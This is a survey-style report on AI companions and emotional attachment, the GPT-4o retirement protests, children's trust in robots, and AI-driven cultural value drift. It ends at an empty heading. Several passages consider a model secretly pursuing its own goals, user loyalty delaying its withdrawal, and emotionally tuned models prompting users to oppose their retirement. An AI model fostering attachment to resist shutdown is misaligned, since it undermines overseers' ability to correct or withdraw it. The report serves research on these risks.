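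An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, and many adults already have one. ("Children raised with AI companions" covers minors.) The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. Of 1,000 such users, 31% called their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was "more complicated" than that.

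Some people become attached to a chatbot without having looked for a companion. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8% of chatbot users gave companionship as their main reason for using one, but 51% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner".

### A month with a warmer AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how attachment develops. The researchers varied how hard an AI system tried to befriend people, using a trained steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a language model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings and take a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They tested five strengths, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest),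 with 0 as the unaltered model.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one of the five versions. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their personal lives or about British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

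The table compares people who had the two warm versions with people who had the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| The AI understands me | 10.3 |
| The AI is engaging | 7.4 |
| I'm sad that this week's conversations are over | 6.0 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
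| AI really is conscious | 4.9 |

These differences would probably be smaller if the comparison were with an ordinary chatbot instead of a deliberately cold one. On average, even people who used the warm versions thought of their AI as more of a tool than a friend.

The two questions about consciousness measure different things, since someone can find a chatbot lifelike without believing that it feels anything, just as people cry over characters in films. The belief that AI is conscious matters more here because it would give people a reason to think that switching a system off could harm it. The researchers measured this belief with five questions, including whether AI assistants feel pain or get upset when someone insults them. Most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious, but a month with a warm version made them a little less sure. A single session had no detectable effect.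 The questions were about AI assistants in general, so one chatbot's manner affected what people believed about others too.

Most of the effects of warmth peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were weaker at 1, perhaps because an AI that claimed to have lived a life put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models from various companies and estimated that the typical one released in 2025 had warmth equivalent to a strength of about 0.3. Newer models tended to be warmer, so commercial chatbots were moving towards the level at which people became most attached.

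### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less every year and crave them just as much. Kirk and colleagues found a mild form of this. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased, and it increased faster among people with the warm versions.

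About 23% of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. Roughly one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. With warm, personal conversations instead of cold, political ones, it was one extra person for every 11.

The results don't entirely fit the idea that people become attached because they feel understood. People who used the warm versions felt better understood on average, but this feeling declined over the month while their sadness at parting grew. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so some of it may have been a reaction to the ending.

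At the end of the study, participants could stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once. But the warm versions did not, on average, receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, so some of this may be politeness.

Using a warm version for a month had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being. Because the participants came from the general population, the trial can't rule out serious harm to vulnerable people, such as the delusions that some have developed while using chatbots.

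The trial therefore supports most of the explanation. Repeated contact with a warm AI made people more attached to it, more inclined to see it as a friend and slightly more inclined to think AI is conscious. But the reported results don't cover whether they became less willing to limit or switch off AI systems. The researchers also tested whether the AI could influence participants' moral judgments and charitable donations, and plan to publish those results separately.

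### People who chose a companion and people who didn't

A smaller trial found much less attachment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 people who finished the three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships.

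Four weeks later, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, while 62% had kept playing the word games. The games included Wordle, which is unusually hard to give up, but the result still suggests that most people don't get hooked on a companion someone else chose for them.

Participants who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, as did those who already had a favourable view of AI. So if a survey finds that people with AI companions are keener on AI than other people, this may be partly because people who are keen on AI take to companions more easily. Guingrich and Graziano also measured general attitudes to AI throughout the trial, but they don't report whether using Replika changed those attitudes. Their data are public, so others could check.

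In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of Replika or Character.AI talked once a week to a chatbot with no designed personality. By the third week, they saw it in much the same way as they saw their own AI companions. This suggests that someone who has bonded with one AI system may bond easily with the next. But the study had no control group, and only 84 people were left in the fourth week. Those who dropped out may have been the ones who didn't take to the chatbot.

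Hwang and colleagues also surveyed 303 users of AI companions about the qualities they saw in their companions. Agency, meaning the capacity to think, plan and act, was the quality most consistently linked to feeling that they had a relationship. As AI systems do more on their own, people may find it easier to see them as someone to have a relationship with.

### The protests over GPT-4o

The largest real case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the old model for most users. Many users protested online under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

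According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these customers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It also said that their feedback had shaped the personality of later models, so the protesters influenced both its new models and how long it kept GPT-4o.

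On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes people on free accounts, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. Protest posts peaked around the removal on 13 February, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protests in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some users were attached to that particular model. One who called their chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

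In the largest study, Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used an AI model to classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. (Posts could give two reasons. Checks on the accuracy of the classification are still incomplete.)

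### Whether the users were taking the AI's side

Some researchers see the protests as a warning. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that once people are attached to a model, even changes made for safety can feel like losing a companion, so companies and regulators have limited time to act. Naito's evidence is 150 posts from the first two days, which show that people were grieving but not what they thought about regulation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a similar concern from another researcher, that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead its users to oppose its retirement.

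Some of the protesters do oppose limits on AI. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a specific demand, 21% objected to this kind of switching, to safety mechanisms or to other changes in how the model behaved. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", so at least one person at the company thought users were defending something unsafe.

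But many users had ordinary reasons to object. GPT-4o was useful to them, they had spent months learning how to work with it, and they thought its replacement was worse. One had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. People have also organised protests when Reddit and Twitter changed their services, without regarding either as a friend.

Much of the anger was about having no say. Lai found that 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice weren't significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. In Wu's study, the most common demand was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, which appeared in 46% of the posts that made demands. These users wanted humans to have more influence over what happens to AI systems, as long as users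 like them had a share of it.

The outcome was also modest. A loyal minority persuaded a company to keep selling a product for six more months, but couldn't save it after that. Accepting government by AI would be a much bigger step, and believing that AI should succeed humanity (covered in "Values that spread through a culture AI helps to write") would be bigger still. Their loyalty didn't extend to AI in general, since many of them loathed GPT-5.

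Loyalty to a single model could still matter for control, because switching off AI means switching off particular systems. If a company discovered that a popular model was secretly pursuing its own goals, it might have to withdraw the model within hours, and restoring it after a day of protest could be disastrous. The GPT-4o case shows that such protests can work, but it is unclear whether they would work against an urgent safety decision. Some users might also give up a companion if they learned that it had been deceiving them.

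### Views on regulation and AI rights

Surveys offer little direct evidence on whether people with AI companions are less willing to restrict AI. The closest evidence comes from *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 101 heavy users of Replika and 101 of ChatGPT. The Replika users generally viewed AI more positively, while the ChatGPT users were more cautious. Companionship could have caused this difference, but it could equally be that people who like AI are more likely to choose Replika. The Replika users were also about eight years older on average.

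The researchers also interviewed 30 users of the two systems and found that people could be deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it was sentient or had rights. Attachment therefore doesn't always lead people to think that an AI system deserves protection. But *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites studies in which Replika users expressed genuine care for the chatbot's supposed well-being.

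*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that members of the public, when asked about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, leaned towards regulating now but against giving such systems civil rights. Researchers could directly test the unproven link between attachment to an AI and taking its side by asking people the same questions before and after they use a warm or a cold chatbot for several months.

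Researchers would need to ask about companies and AI systems separately. Someone who loves their AI companion might want strict laws to stop its maker from deleting it, and if the survey covered only support for regulating AI, they would be counted as favouring control of AI.

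## Children raised with AI companions

An adult who grows fond of a chatbot usually has commitments built up over decades, such as a marriage, a religion or a political party, while a nine-year-old has far fewer. If AI systems helped form people's values in childhood, nobody would need to change them later.

### The comparison with religion

The online post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that adults are hard to convert because they already hold competing ideas. Religions have therefore grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and official adoption. An AI system that found adults too hard to manipulate could target children, as religions have.

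Religions that grow through births usually reach children through their parents, who take them to services and often choose their school. A companion app has to compete with the parents' influence. A closer parallel to a religious upbringing would be a family whose parents already accept AI's authority and teach their children to do the same.

The definition of value corruption doesn't fit young children well, because it depends on what someone would have rejected beforehand, and a six-year-old has no settled view about who should govern society. Every upbringing also shapes a child's values without the child's informed consent. The philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested a different standard, that children have a right to an "open future", which means reaching adulthood still able to choose between ways of life. By that standard, an AI companion would wrong a child if it left them unable to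 take human self-government seriously, even if they were content with this as an adult.

### How many children use chatbots

Four large surveys give recent figures. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), and Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) gives British figures. For *Talking to machines*, eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children in early 2026.

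| Survey | Country and ages | Have used | Personal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Chatbots: 64% | Emotional support or advice: 12% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | Chatbots: 67% | Discussing feelings or personal problems: 37% of AI users |
| Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | AI: 56% | Someone to talk to or "as a friend": 11% |
| eSafety | Australia, 10–17 | AI assistants: 78%; AI companions: 8% | Chatting about feelings or challenges: 22% of users |

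The share of children who use AI companions depends heavily on how surveys define a companion. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives a figure about nine times that of the Australian survey. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the Common Sense survey counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them as digital friends. The Australian survey treated assistants and companions as separate products, although half of the children who used assistants had used them for personal or social reasons.

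The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of American nine-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, rising to 73% by age 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots.

Most children still take important questions to people. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For decisions about their future, 75% chose an adult and 5% a chatbot. But among children who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower, 16% would go to a chatbot first about their feelings, compared with 2% of the happiest. If companions shape children's values, they may mainly affect an unhappy minority.

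### Whose word children take

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes a standard test psychologists use to study whom children believe. A child watches two people name familiar objects. One names them correctly, and the other gets them wrong, for example by calling a ball a shoe. The child then has to choose which of them to believe about something new, such as the name of a strange object. Preschool children tend to believe the one who was right before.

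Researchers have repeated the test with a robot in place of one of the people. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a human and a robot. The children preferred whichever had been accurate, and when both had been accurate, they tended to prefer the robot.

Children seem to start out favouring humans. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) reports that three-year-olds had no preference between a competent robot and an incompetent human, while five-year-olds preferred the robot, even when it looked like a truck. *Shall I Trust You?* describes a trust game in which three-year-olds at first trusted a human more readily than a robot, but seven-year-olds generally trusted the robot more.

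Children may also judge a machine's mistakes less harshly. Stower and colleagues found that children thought an unreliable human, but not an unreliable robot, was acting on purpose. This tolerance may not last, however. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* reports on a word-guessing game with 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults. The older children were less trusting than the younger children or the adults, especially after their partner made errors.

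Trusting a machine about the name of an object is very different from trusting it about right and wrong. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) came closer to testing moral trust. Across three studies, they showed 287 children aged six to nine robots that looked the same apart from their colour. They described one as able to think and remember, another as able to feel love and know what is nice or mean, and a third as able to feel hunger and pain. Children trusted the thinking robot over the loving one about facts, but not about social behaviour. So children may not treat a chatbot as an authority on how to live just because it is good at homework, but they might trust a companion they see as both clever and caring about both facts and social behaviour.

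Older children seem to judge chatbots more carefully. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), middle-school pupils trusted the chatbots they had built more than the designs' quality justified, while high-school pupils' trust was more conditional. The two groups had different lessons and schedules, so age may not explain the difference.

### Whether children think machines can suffer

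Young children are much more willing than adults to believe that a robot has feelings. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told 116 children and 156 adults stories in which a boy pushes or insults Drew, who is a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the version. Participants rated from 0 to 3 how much this hurt Drew and how much Drew could feel emotions such as fear and happiness.

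| Average rating | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: how much it hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: how much it hurt | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Children: capacity to feel | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Adults: capacity to feel | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In another experiment with 148 children aged five to ten, the older ones attributed less feeling to the robot and were more willing to say that harming it was okay. The researchers also gave 151 children four tokens each to exchange for a prize or give away. The children gave about as many to the robot as to the boy, although older children gave the robot fewer. Some also gave tokens to a rock, so they may have been playing along or trying to look generous in front of the experimenter.

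If today's children follow the same path, most of their early sympathy for machines will fade before they can vote. But the children studied heard stories about a humanoid robot, and hadn't spent years talking to a chatbot that remembered their birthday and claimed to miss them. Nobody knows whether that experience would slow or stop the loss of sympathy. Even if it did, people would keep believing that machines can suffer, which could make them protective of AI without changing their values.

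### The impressionable years

The "impressionable years" hypothesis in political science is that people are most open to changing their political attitudes in late adolescence and early adulthood, often defined as ages 18 to 25, and much less open afterwards. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested it in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), using surveys that questioned the same Americans several times. The youngest adults' attitudes changed most, and attitudes became much more stable soon afterwards. This fitted the hypothesis better than the rival idea that people grow steadily more resistant to change throughout life.

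Experiences in early adulthood can have lasting effects on people's beliefs. Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo's *Growing up in a Recession* (2014) compared Americans who had lived through different economic conditions. Those who experienced a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were more likely to believe that success depends on luck and to favour government redistribution.

The best-known case is Bennington College in Vermont, where the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students in the 1930s. Many came from conservative families and became more liberal at the college, and most were still fairly liberal decades later. Newcomb thought this was partly because they had chosen husbands and friends who shared their new views. An AI companion could support a young person's views in a similar way, and might stay with them longer than most friends do.

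This evidence is mostly about political attitudes, which may be easier to change than values. It also points to a later age than the argument about children assumes. An 18-year-old may be more open to political influence than a 30-year-old even if a seven-year-old is not. If the hypothesis is right, companions might influence the politics of people who are already adults the most.

Rules that protect only minors don't cover young adults, who are also among the heaviest users of chatbots for emotional support. About 20% of American adults under 30 say they use chatbots this way (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026), compared with 10% of all American adults (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

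### How fast a new generation changes a population

Suppose that 20% of today's adults accept AI authority, meaning they would let AI systems make major public decisions that people couldn't overrule. Each year, 1.7% of adults die and the same number of young people take their place. If 50% of the new adults accept AI authority and nobody changes their mind, overall acceptance after *t* years is

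20 + (50 − 20) × 0.017*t*

After 20 years, new adults make up 34% of the population, and overall acceptance is about 30%. The table also shows what would happen if acceptance among new adults were 80% or 100%. (All the acceptance rates are invented.)

| Acceptance among new adults | After 5 years | After 20 years | Years to reach half of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 30% | 59 |
| 80% | 25% | 40% | 29 |
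| 100% | 27% | 47% | 22 |

Even if every new adult accepted AI authority, it would take 22 years for acceptance to reach half the population. There is also a delay at the start, because a child who gets a companion at nine can't vote for another nine years and would probably wait decades more to run a ministry or a large company.

AI is developing much faster than this. ChatGPT was less than four years old when Common Sense Media found that 86% of American children had used some form of AI, and by then chatbots could out-argue champion debaters. In four years, the 50% case would raise overall acceptance by only two points. If people lose control of AI within five years, as David Dalrymple thought possible, upbringing is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Upbringing matters more if people lose control over several decades, or if they might otherwise try to regain it long after losing it.

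Adults can also change their minds. In the 50% case, overall acceptance rises by about half a point a year. If acceptance among existing adults rose at that rate, the effect would be roughly the same and wouldn't depend on children growing up.

### What young people think of AI

The calculation assumes that the new generation will be more accepting than the old one, and the surveys give only mixed support for this. Among the American teenagers McClain and colleagues surveyed, 36% expected AI to affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years, and 15% for the worse. They were less hopeful about its effect on society, which 31% expected to be positive and 26% negative.

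The researchers also asked teenagers whether AI would do certain jobs better or worse than people. The teenagers seem more willing to learn from AI than to let it judge them. Teaching a skill was the only task where more of them chose AI over people. On hiring, the task that gave AI the most obvious power over others, 47% said AI would be worse and 15% said better.

Children who often use AI are more optimistic about its effects on their lives, according to Common Sense Media, but this may be because optimistic children use it more. Heavy use doesn't always mean enthusiasm. Only 11% of teenage users in the Youth AI Safety Institute's figures enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without.

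Young adults are in some ways more worried about AI than older adults. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and forming relationships. Findings on trust are mixed. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites research in which younger people trusted voice assistants more than older people did, but trusted self-driving cars and customer-service chatbots less.

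If only 10% of new adults accepted AI authority, overall acceptance would fall from 20% to about 17% in 20 years. Young people who are open to influence can also turn against AI, perhaps because it takes the jobs they had hoped for. But general attitudes to AI are a poor guide to whether people would let it overrule them. A single survey also can't show whether today's teenagers will keep their views as they age.

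### Age limits and their gaps

Character.AI, one of the most popular companion services among teenagers, shows how quickly the rules for minors have changed. According to Robb, a researcher who has studied teenagers' use of companions, the company banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides. It settled several of these suits in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company may have lost users because of the ban, but the lawsuits make it hard to tell how much this contributed to the bankruptcy.

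The bankruptcy left it unclear who would get the children's conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general opposed the sale of user data. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That wording may not protect people who wrote to the chatbots as children and have since turned 18. A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

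California took a milder approach with its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026. Companies must make it clear that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexually explicit content and, during long conversations, remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law doesn't ban minors from using companions. Its reminders might correct a minor's belief that a chatbot is human, but adults become attached to chatbots they know aren't human, and teenagers probably can too.

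The *Education Week* article *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* reported in September 2026 that the two largest American school districts had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban applies to elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium applies to all students. But Common Sense Media found that 78% of the children who used AI did so on their own devices, compared with 44% on school devices, so most could continue using it at home.

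These measures respond to self-harm, sexual content and lost learning. None directly limits what a chatbot may teach a child to care about. Age limits on companion apps also do not cover general assistants, which far more children use.

### What a cohort study would need to measure

A cohort study follows the same people over time, which most current surveys don't do. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children. Ofcom's *Children’s Media Use and Attitudes* (2026) describes a project that interviews the same children every year where possible, but it has only 17 children.

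Researchers would need to measure children's values before the children started using chatbots heavily, since heavy users may already differ from other children. Research on mental health already has this problem. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the psychologist Anne Maheux suggests that distressed children may seek out AI, which may then make their distress worse.

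Following eight-year-olds to the end of the impressionable years would take 17 years, and the results might come too late to use. Researchers could instead recruit groups aged 8, 12, 16 and 20 and follow each for five years. Together the groups would cover ages 8 to 25, and the overlaps would let researchers compare people of the same age born in different years. To reliably detect a difference between 45% and 50% acceptance of AI authority, they would need about 1,600 people in each group they compared, plus extras to replace dropouts.

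With the families' permission, the study should record what the chatbots said, because hours of use don't show whether a child got help with algebra or advice about whom to obey. It should also measure the values of parents and friends, who might influence both the child's values and the child's use of AI. School bans could provide a useful comparison if they changed children's total use, including at home.

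The children should regularly complete an age-appropriate version of the Schwartz values questionnaire and answer separate questions about whether AI can suffer and whether it makes good decisions. Researchers should then ask them whether an AI system should be able to overrule an elected government, and whether they would give up their own companion if experts found it dangerous. To judge whether a child's future had stayed open, researchers would also need to know whether the child had met people who disagreed with the chatbot and could explain why.

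## Values that spread through a culture AI helps to write

Children also pick up values from other people and from songs, jokes and news, some of which AI now helps to write. More than a billion people use language models, most often for writing, editing and generating ideas, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). If AI changes which ideas people produce, repeat and reward, the mix of values in a society could shift without anyone planning it or any chatbot trying to persuade people.

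This is change by selection, and a small advantage can go a long way. Suppose that 1% of people hold some idea, and that in each round of copying it spreads by a fraction *s* more than its rivals. After *n* rounds, the ratio of people who hold it to people who don't is

(1/99) × (1 + *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a 10% advantage, the idea reaches half the population after 49 rounds. That takes less than a year if each round lasts a week, as it might for a joke, but about 1,200 years if each round lasts 25 years, as it might for a value that people mostly learn from their parents. These numbers are invented. AI could speed up the spread by increasing the advantage or shortening the rounds.

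### Persuasion tools that people use on themselves

In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that better persuasion tools would change which ideologies survive. He listed "analyzers" that work out which messages succeed with which people, "feeders" that choose what people see, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. His more speculative examples were drugs that make people suggestible and messages that work like a magic spell. He thought these messages would probably fail on humans but might work on AI systems, because an attacker could steal a copy of a system and test messages on it until one worked.

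People might also use these tools on themselves. In Kokotajlo's deliberately absurd example, some people program a tool, as a joke, to make people want as many paperclips as possible. The tool has no goals of its own, but when they try it, it works, and they keep using it so that they never lose interest in paperclips. Kokotajlo thought real people would instead use such tools to strengthen whatever beliefs they already had, and that an effect of a few percentage points would be enough to matter.

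Kokotajlo expected fewer and more powerful ideologies, because the largest would have the most money and data for building tools. A reader suggested that the number might stay the same while each ideology became "stickier", and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be the better way to put it. He expected slow progress, improving defences and a moderate decline in how well societies reason together, but did not expect AI to drive the world insane. The decline would make it harder for societies to deal with the dangers of AI. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment.

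Some of this has held up well, including the prediction that persuasive chatbots would emerge and gradually improve. But tailoring messages to the individual has added little so far, though Kokotajlo thought large amounts of data would make it powerful. The best tools may not be limited to the biggest ideologies either, since small, free models can also be made persuasive.

Chatbots with an ideological slant already exist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that Elon Musk has described the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke", and that some Chinese models reportedly refuse politically sensitive requests. Someone who picks a chatbot because it shares their politics is using a mild persuasion tool on themselves. The experiments in "How far conversation with AI moves opinions" can't show whether picking such a chatbot makes people more committed to their views, because the researchers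 chose which side the chatbot took.

### Values that are easy to adopt

Christiano replied to Kokotajlo that the problem wasn't really about AI. Some values spread more easily than others whatever the technology, and he called these values "attractive". He reasoned as follows:

1. The most attractive values after a technological change will probably resemble the most attractive ones just before it, so many people will already hold them.

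2. If an attractive value isn't already common, somebody will introduce it. When two sides compete for a person's support, one of them would gain if that person moved towards the more attractive value, so that side will promote it.

3. Arbitrary goals will lose. People trying to make others care about paperclips would be at a big disadvantage against people promoting almost any normal human value.

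None of this guarantees that attractive values are good. The usual hope is that reflection will lead people to wiser versions of their current values. But a new technology might change how people reflect, which would give them reason to care which technologies arrive instead of accepting whatever values result.

Christiano thought this applied to anything that changes how people argue, including better education. The influence of persuasion depends on how good people are at it relative to the other skills that shape the future. If AI made people twice as persuasive but ten times better at science, planning and checking claims, persuasion might have less influence than it does now.

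Christiano also suggested a rough limit on how much to worry about drift. If a future with drifted values is worth a fraction *v* of an ideal one, preventing the drift gains 1 − *v*, while saving the drifted future from extinction gains *v*. The two are equally important if *v* is 0.5. He found it very hard to justify caring ten times as much about drift as about extinction, which would require a *v* of about 0.09.

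Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips but doubted the first step. Species take thousands of years or more to adapt to a new environment. Ideas adapt much faster, but technology might keep changing their environment before ideas suited to it can appear and spread. Today's common values would then be a poor guide to the most attractive values of the next decade. He also pointed out that few conflicts are purely zero-sum. Both sides might be worse off if everyone ended up with the most attractive values, in which case neither would want to promote them.

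If Kokotajlo is right, the values that eventually prevail could be stranger than Christiano expected. But a slow response also means that people's existing values survive longer, and that people have more time to notice something replacing those values.

Some experiments support Christiano's view that human minds limit what can spread. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes studies in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. The groups developed surprisingly similar systems because their members, though they thought in different ways, shared weak biases. In other experiments, minority ideas beat majority ones when they suited human thinking better.

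However, it may be getting harder to predict which values will prevail. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that AI lets researchers measure a culture more precisely but makes its future less predictable, because AI is now also changing that culture.

### When ideas no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has roughly served human interests because humans take part in it. Until recently, only people could invent, repeat and act on ideas. Ideas that ruined their followers tended to lose them, so culture stayed within limits that kept people alive and productive, even though nobody was directing it. This protection was incomplete, since destructive ideologies have killed millions of people before failing.

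Ideas that harm their followers are less likely to spread when they depend on those followers to pass them on. AI weakens this protection because AI systems can write stories, articles and jokes, and can pass ideas to each other as well as to people. Ideas that suit AI systems gain an advantage, whether or not they are good for humans. New versions of an idea can also appear faster than people can find out which ones are harmful. In the extreme case, an ideology that favoured human extinction could flourish, because harming its human followers would no longer stop it from spreading.

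Culture also interacts with the economy and politics. Widespread admiration for AI makes it easier to let AI systems take over jobs and decisions, and companies that profit from this can pay for more culture that promotes that admiration.

This kind of selection might begin well before AI systems work alone. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive, the values expressed in their work could spread even if they differ from those people would express unaided. For example, a publisher using AI might release ten times as many children's books as its rivals, and its books would influence more children even if parents thought each one slightly worse.

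*Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people may not notice. Culture shapes the standards by which people judge culture, so a gradual shift may never feel like a loss. The paper concludes that consumer boycotts, elections and public consultations are not enough to protect people, because all of these depend on somebody objecting. (Whether such a shift could be undone later is a matter for the next section.)

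### Whether people would push back

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), accepts that culture loses an important constraint once the economy no longer needs human labour, but he thinks humans would still control demand. Even if AI produced most films and articles, humans would own most of the wealth, and few of them would pay for an ideology that called for their deaths. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. He thinks well-aligned AI leaving all humans without power is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

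Kulveit replied that consumers largely get their preferences from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but influence right-wing American discussion on X. Davidson answered that the comparison was imperfect, because humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. Another participant expected many owners to have their systems produce whatever attracted the most clicks, as clickbait writers already do.

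Copying people who flourish is a good defence against harms that show in individual lives, such as an addiction to short videos, but it may not protect human control. Someone who lets AI make all their decisions might earn more and seem happier than someone who makes their own, and others would then copy them by deferring to AI too. Davidson himself briefly describes a scenario in which people adopt ideologies that justify handing more to AI, because doing so gives each of them an advantage over other humans.

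One commenter took comfort from the French court before the Revolution, which read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because none of its flatterers was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if 99% of AI-written content favoured rule by AI, the other 1% might be almost as entertaining, and people could choose the side they found more appealing, but only if they came across both.

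The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asks when humans ever controlled such processes. He also sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people, especially American systems with Chinese ones, and he expects checks and balances to last. Kulveit and colleagues can accept that nobody has ever steered culture, because they claim only that it has mostly served people. Their argument doesn't depend on collusion either, since an idea can spread by selection without agreement among the systems that repeat it. Rival systems might still help by keeping a wider range of ideas in circulation.

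Jedlička objects instead that the feedback loops described in *Gradual Disempowerment* only make things worse. New machinery has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who attacked power looms in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it, people who lose out to organise against it, and the result to differ between countries. But he concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so resistance could be common and still fail.

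### Words that people learned from ChatGPT

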